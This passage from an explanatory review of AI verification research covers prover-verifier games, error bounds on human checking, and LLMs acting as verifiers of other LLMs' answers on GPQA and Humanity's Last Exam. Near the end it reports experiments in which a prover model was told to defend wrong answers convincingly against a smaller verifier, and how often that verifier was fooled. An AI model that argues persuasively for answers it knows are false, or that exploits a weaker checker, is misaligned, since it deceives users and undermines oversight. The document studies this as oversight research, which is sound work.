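Keeping the verifier fixed also changes the effect of failed training. Amit and colleagues train the model either by having it imitate accepted exchanges or by rewarding it when the verifier accepts. Their convergence guarantee for imitation assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network isn't one, so the model may well miss its best response. It then fails to prove some correct answers, and the user sees the verifier reject them. In a prover-verifier game, where the verifier is trained too, the same failure can make an unsound verifier look sound, and the user has no sign of the problem.

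A hand-designed check still needs someone to carry it out correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who checks a language model's claim and sometimes slips. If a false claim passes a properly executed check with probability at most $q$, and the person executes the check properly with probability at least $c$, the false claim passes with probability at most

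$$1-c(1-q).$$

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the product of two matrices. If the person multiplies them correctly 93.8% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be up to 6.2%. The person could instead multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Doing this easier check five times lowers the limit to 3.3%, but it also lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product from 93.8% to 91.1%. The reliability figures are assumptions, since the researchers didn't test any people.

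Some claims cannot be checked this efficiently. If a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and a reviewer tests one at random each time, a test has only a 1% chance of landing on a single violated requirement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if each test is 90% reliable, the reviewer would need more than 300 tests to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Over that many tests, the reviewer would almost certainly make a mistake.

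Hand-designed verifiers also need a precise definition of a correct answer. Hammond and Adam-Day want verifiers to learn because they are interested in tasks for which writing a formal specification is impractical or impossible.

### Verifiers near the limit of their competence

Two papers from 2026 tested a language model as the verifier, without any hand-designed check or special training. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

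They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Zhang and colleagues later separated the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
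| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 93.5% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 97.6% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) | 97.3% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 15.2% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 59.0% |

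(*Trust but Verify* gives different figures for the first pair, with 77% of answers accepted and 84.2% of those correct.)

The last column can make a verifier look better than it is. With Flash-Lite as the verifier, 97.3% of accepted answers were right, but mainly because the prover was nearly always right. Flash-Lite accepted three of the eight wrong answers it was given. Eight is too few to estimate how often it accepts wrong answers, so this record contains almost no information about soundness.

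Haiku's results show that a verifier can fail on harder questions. On GPQA it accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and the answers it accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku may have been no worse than chance, but its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. That would explain the pattern, though neither paper analyses which claims the verifier challenged.

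A good overall result can also hide a weak area. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the others overall and 49.1 points more accurate in mathematics, but 24.3 points less accurate in engineering. Engineering had only 25 questions, about 5% of the test, so its result hardly affected the total and could be due to chance.

In all these runs the prover was giving its best answer. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA question, and Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be chance. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 15%, but the comparison is rough because there were only 47 of them and they probably fell on harder questions. A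 prover that could choose its questions could choose those harder ones. These deceptive provers couldn't choose and weren't trained against Haiku, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat 6% or 9% as a limit on what other provers could achieve.
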